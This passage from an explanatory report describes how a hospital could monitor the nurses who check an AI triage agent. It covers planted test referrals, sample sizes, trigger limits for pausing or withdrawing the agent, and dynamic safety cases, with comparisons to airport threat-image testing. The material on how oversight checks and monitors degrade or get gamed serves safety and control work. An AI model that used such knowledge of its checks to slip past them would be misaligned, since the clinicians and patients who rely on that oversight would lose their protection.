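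The hospital should still deploy the agent in stages so that fewer patients are affected if something goes wrong. If it has twenty clinics of equal size, it could start with six, add six more each quarter if results are good, and leave the last two without the agent. Those two would miss about 48 × 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 4.8 more urgent cases a year than with it. In return, one nurse would stay in full practice. A hospital that can't join a shared study may decide this isn't worth the extra missed cases.

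### What to measure

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, build a safety indicator from a metric, a threshold, and an exposure, which is the length of time or number of events the measurement covers. "Nurses catch at least half of the planted errors" has no exposure, so a manager could satisfy it by measuring a single good week. "Nurses catch at least 65 of the 130 errors planted this quarter" adds the exposure.

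UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, distinguishes leading indicators, which can reveal a problem before it causes harm, from lagging ones, which count harm that has already happened. Lagging indicators alone don't satisfy the standard, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). For the hospital, late cancer diagnoses are a lagging indicator, and the table lists leading ones.

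| Indicator | How the hospital measures it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Nurses sort old referrals with known diagnoses, without the agent's answer | Mistaking a harder set of referrals for lost skill; nurses at a hospital without the agent can sit the same test |
| Catch rate | Planted errors | Planting errors that are easier than the agent's own |
| Share reviewed | Logs of whether a nurse opened the letter before approving | Counting every click on "approve" as a check |
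| Queues | Daily waiting times for urgent tests, and the agent's requests as a share of capacity | Averaging urgent and routine requests together |
| Permissions | A monthly comparison of what the agent can do alone with the list from launch | Overlooking changes that arrive through a supplier's default settings |

Logs need to define carefully what counts as relying on the AI. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 16-week study of 919 replies, clinicians started from the AI's draft 58 percent of the time. But they kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43 percent of those replies, or about a quarter of the total. Counting only how often clinicians started from the draft would have greatly overestimated how much they relied on it. For AI that reads prostate biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends recording the model version,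 the AI's output, the final diagnosis, and whether and why the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing that output. The hospital could keep much the same record for each referral.

### Planted errors

A planted error must never affect a real patient, and the safest way to ensure this is to use a fictional one. Someone outside the team writes a referral letter about a fictional person with signs of an urgent illness, and the testing software labels it "routine". The fictional patient has a reserved number that the appointment, laboratory and scan systems reject. As soon as the nurse approves or corrects the label, the screen shows that the referral was a test, and it leaves the queue. Each evening, someone counts the planted referrals that were added and removed. Changing the label on a real letter would be more realistic, but a single failure to remove the false label might delay care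 for a patient with cancer.

Airports have the longest experience with planting test cases. Threat Image Projection puts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real baggage and records whether the screener notices. The US aviation regulator deployed it in late 1999 but shut it down right after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for fear of delays and panic. It was still not in regular use two years later, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003). The measurement therefore stopped when the country was most worried about what screeners might miss, and a hospital under pressure in winter could easily suspend its own tests in the same way.

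GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes later, more mundane problems. Screeners who found less than a set percentage of planted images in a month had to retrain. But software problems kept the system off for long periods on some new X-ray machines, and in 2013 nearly 14 percent of airports sent in no results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, had no process for identifying these airports. GAO later reported that TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

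The TSA also had local staff run tests in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests, probably because they had sometimes recognised the local testers. The gap shrank after headquarters discussed the results with the airports. For the same reason, the hospital should have outsiders write its planted referrals.

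Planted test images are hard to make realistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. Screeners at the airport had found 88 percent of these images. About a third of the 600 looked wrong, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. This was true of 65 percent of images planted on loose items in trays but only 8 percent of those on bags. The airport's screeners may therefore have found some of the images by noticing that they looked fake.

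### Whether planting changes vigilance

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting extra ones might make them more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 percent of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images with a known T and gave feedback on them, students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any more false alarms.

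When students had to look for either a T or an O, though, they improved at finding each letter only in proportion to how often the researchers planted it. They improved little, if at all, at finding a letter that was never planted. Feedback wasn't essential, but it helped, particularly with the less frequent letter.

Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports that used planted images detected more threats than airports that didn't. More recent performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works now.

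Planting errors at the hospital may raise the catch rate as well as measure it, so a catch rate of 0.60 measured with ten planted errors a week applies only while the planting continues. The improvement may also be small, because ten planted errors would raise the agent's missed urgent cases from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent of the decisions nurses see, whereas the students' targets went from 10 to 25 percent of images. If all the planted letters describe weight loss, nurses may get better at noticing weight loss but nothing else.

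### How many cases a test needs

A small test can't distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Hickey and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of cases *n* needed in each of two periods to tell a proportion *p*₁ from a proportion *p*₂, where *p̄* is the average of the two:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, meaning a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

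For catch rates of 0.75 and 0.50, *p̄* is 0.625. The first term is 1.96 × 0.685 = 1.342 and the second is 0.84 × 0.661 = 0.556. The square of their sum is 3.60, and dividing by 0.25² gives 57.6, so the hospital needs 58 planted errors in each period to tell the two rates apart. At ten a week, each period lasts six weeks. Detecting a fall half as large, to 0.625, would take about 215 planted errors in each period, or more than five months.

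Nurses' unaided skill is much harder to measure on ordinary work. Distinguishing a 3 percent miss rate from a 6 percent one takes about 750 urgent cases in each period, which is 15 weeks of the hospital's urgent referrals. Nurses would have to sort all of them without the agent, and the hospital would then need to wait for the diagnoses.

The Kenyan trial had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Among its 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of those whose clinical officer had the AI and 2.0 percent of the rest. After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The AI could therefore have cut the odds of failure by nearly half or raised them slightly. By the formula, distinguishing 2.2 percent from 2.0 percent would require about 80,000 patients in each group.

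The test can be much shorter if it uses harder cases. In the earlier two-category example, nurses working alone miss 13 percent of hard urgent cases. A test with 145 hard cases, or about 15 for each nurse, would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate to 26 percent. The hospital can get these cases from old or simulated referrals in an afternoon. It should use the result to detect change, not as the miss rate on ordinary referrals, and convert between the two only with a good estimate of how many real cases are hard.

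The formula treats every case as independent. If two of the ten nurses review most of the planted errors, the test mostly measures those two nurses' performance, and the hospital needs to spread the errors more widely and evenly across nurses.

### Trigger limits

A trigger limit is a value of a safety indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. The invented hospital sets these:

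| Measured *s* × *c* | Missed urgent cases a week | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 1 or fewer | Continue, and expand if the other indicators are good |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 1 to 1.2 | Restore every waived check and test again within six weeks |
| Below 0.40 | More than 1.2 | Stop expansion, so no new clinics or permissions |
| Below 0.33 | More than 1.34 | Return to the earlier process, with nurses sorting every referral themselves |

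The limit of 0.40 is just above 0.37, the highest plausible break-even value given the uncertainty in the baseline. Below the limit, the hospital can no longer be confident that patients are better off than before, so it shouldn't extend the agent to more patients.

The hospital must return to the earlier process before *s* × *c* falls to 0.25, so the limit on the measured value has to be higher to allow for measurement error. With 130 planted errors and every decision checked, a measured catch rate of 0.33 has a margin of 0.08, so the true value could be as low as 0.25 and the limit should be 0.33. With only 58 planted errors, the limit would be about 0.38, which leaves almost no room between stopping expansion and abandoning the arrangement. Planting more errors therefore gives the hospital more time to fix a problem.

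Small tests also cause more false alarms. If the true catch rate is 0.50 and nurses check everything, the measured rate will fall below 0.40 by chance about 7 percent of the time with 58 planted errors, and about 1 percent of the time with 130. Managers who dislike a result will be tempted to call it chance, and sometimes they'll be right. The rule should be to act first and repeat the test afterwards, because a mistaken pause delays expansion by a few weeks, while a real decline harms patients until someone responds.

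The log shows the share of decisions reviewed almost exactly, but it is hard to confirm that errors are as common in unchecked decisions as in checked ones, because only about 2 in 1,000 decisions are missed urgent cases. Someone who carefully reviewed 100 unchecked decisions a week could expect to find fewer than three such cases in a quarter. A sample of this size can reveal a clinic where the agent is doing very badly, but not a modest difference in error rates.

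In the two-year decline described earlier, *s* × *c* falls to 0.44 after 12 months. The limits then require managers to restore the waived checks, which would raise it to 0.55. If they did nothing, *s* × *c* would fall to about 0.37 after 15 months, 0.30 after 18 and 0.25 after 21. Quarterly tests would then probably stop expansion at month 15 and return the hospital to sorting by hand at month 18, three months before it reached its baseline.

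Someone has to be able to pause or stop the agent without asking the people whose budgets will bear the cost. A nurse in charge of a shift could pause it in one clinic. A clinical safety officer could stop it across the hospital, at night if necessary, without the finance department's agreement. Restarting it should require the person who signed the safety case to accept the new evidence in writing.

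### Keeping the ability to withdraw

Returning to the earlier process works only if the hospital still has people who can do it. If it has cut nurses' hours to the 17 a week needed for checking, they can read only 340 letters a week from scratch, which adds 660 to the backlog each week. After four weeks, more than 2,600 referrals are waiting, and nobody knows which of them are urgent.

Withdrawing the agent can be harmful even with enough staff if nurses have lost skill. Nurses whose unaided miss rate has doubled to 6 percent miss more urgent cases than the agent does with no checking at all. At a miss rate of 4 percent, they miss as many as the unchecked agent. A rate of 6 percent is tolerable under the safety case during a four-week outage, but a hospital that plans to withdraw the agent if checking is weak needs its nurses' miss rate to stay well below 4 percent.

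If the agent is sound but the checks have failed, the hospital can keep it as a second opinion by having nurses decide before they see its answer. With the earlier figures for easy and hard cases, the hospital would then miss about 0.47 urgent cases a week even if the nurses' miss rate doubled, provided a second nurse settles every disagreement correctly. Like sorting by hand, this takes at least 50 hours of nurses' time a week, so the hospital would lose both options if it cut those nurses' posts.

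The institution should also rehearse going back to work without the agent. For example, a clinic can work without it for one day each quarter while someone records how many letters the nurses finish. Staff may also find that the old forms no longer exist or that nobody has the password to the old queue.

### Safety cases that change with the data

Someone has to connect these measurements to the argument, or the safety case will still rest on the catch rate from launch. In a dynamic safety case, people use operating data to update the claims the data bear on. Denney and Pai, who helped develop the idea, use the example of an aircraft that taxis itself. The target is that it leaves the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations, which is far too rare to monitor directly. They therefore divide the target among the safeguards and measure, for example, how often the camera-based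 steering fails to switch off when it should. The hospital likewise measures *s* and *c* instead of waiting for missed cancers.

Denney and Pai's main concern is practical drift. For example, an airport might delay the switch-off to free the runway sooner. The aircraft would still appear safe, but its risk would exceed the level regulators approved. Their framework is meant to calculate that change in risk, but they had only a preliminary software implementation.

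In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) raise confidence in a claim while no violations occur and cut it promptly when one does. They tried this in a simulation of a car that detects traffic cones. In the framework of *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), operating data can also reopen a claim that had seemed settled.

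These methods need the right indicator. The hospital should base its confidence on the share of planted errors that nurses catch, because nurses could find fewer real errors either when there are fewer to find or when their attention fades.

Many institutions also have agents that no safety engineer has seen. A July 2026 proposal by Levy and Berger, *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, considers agents that ordinary staff build with simple tools. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, one such agent had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would detect that it had stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody could answer.

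Levy and Berger propose listing everything an agent depends on and writing a "readiness contract" that sets the minimum conditions for using it. For an agent that extracts data from documents, these conditions include access to current sources, output in the right format, and a valid owner. Software checks the conditions on a schedule and after changes, classifies any failure, and reports it to the owner. The institution also decides who takes over if the owner leaves and when to retire the agent.

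Levy and Berger tested a prototype on six scenarios, and its decisions matched the expected ones in all six. When it couldn't inspect something, it reported the answer as unknown instead of assuming that all was well, which is a good rule for the hospital too. But they wrote the scenarios and expected answers themselves, and didn't measure how many real failures the prototype would miss. The prototype also runs on a language model, so it can degrade in the same ways as the agents it checks.

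None of their nine types of failure covers the skill or attention of the people who check the agent. The hospital could add two conditions to such a contract: a catch rate measured within the last three months, and enough nurses who have recently sorted referrals alone.

Most of this work still consists of proposals and demonstrations. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards and don't connect them to evidence that an auditor could use. In healthcare, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that little direct evidence exists so far about monitoring AI in live use. A hospital with one agent can manage with a spreadsheet that links each subclaim to its latest result, its limit and a named person.

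### How monitoring fails

An indicator can become unreliable once people's jobs depend on it. If managers rank nurses by the planted errors they find, nurses may warn each other when a batch arrives. The score then rises while the real catch rate stays the same or falls. The hospital can reduce the temptation by using team results to change how checking works and individual results only to offer practice. It should also compare the scores with later diagnoses. If patients' records show clearly more missed cases than the measured *s* × *c* predicts, the indicator is wrong. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring indicators in a similar way, by looking for losses that no lower-level indicator predicted.

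Alarms also fail when nobody is responsible for responding to them, as when Knight Capital's staff left 97 automated emails unread. Each of the hospital's limits needs a named person to act on it, a deputy and a deadline for acting. Someone also needs to be responsible for noticing missing results, which the TSA had no way to do. The hospital could treat a quarter without a valid test as if the result had fallen below 0.40, so that managers could not avoid a bad result by postponing the test.

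A model update can make earlier data irrelevant. The new version may make different mistakes, so nurses' success at catching planted copies of the old ones is no longer good evidence that they will catch the new ones. Ratiu and colleagues explain that UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the version they came from and to consider changing the indicators with each update. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update have documented approval and a plan for going back to the previous version.

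If the hospital plants ten errors a week, it needs six weeks to collect the 58 required to test one version of the model. If the supplier updates the model every month, the hospital can't test any version adequately. It can negotiate for a version that stays fixed for at least a quarter, or plant more errors after each update and check everything until the results are in. Its tests of unaided skill remain valid when the model changes, because the nurses take them without the agent.
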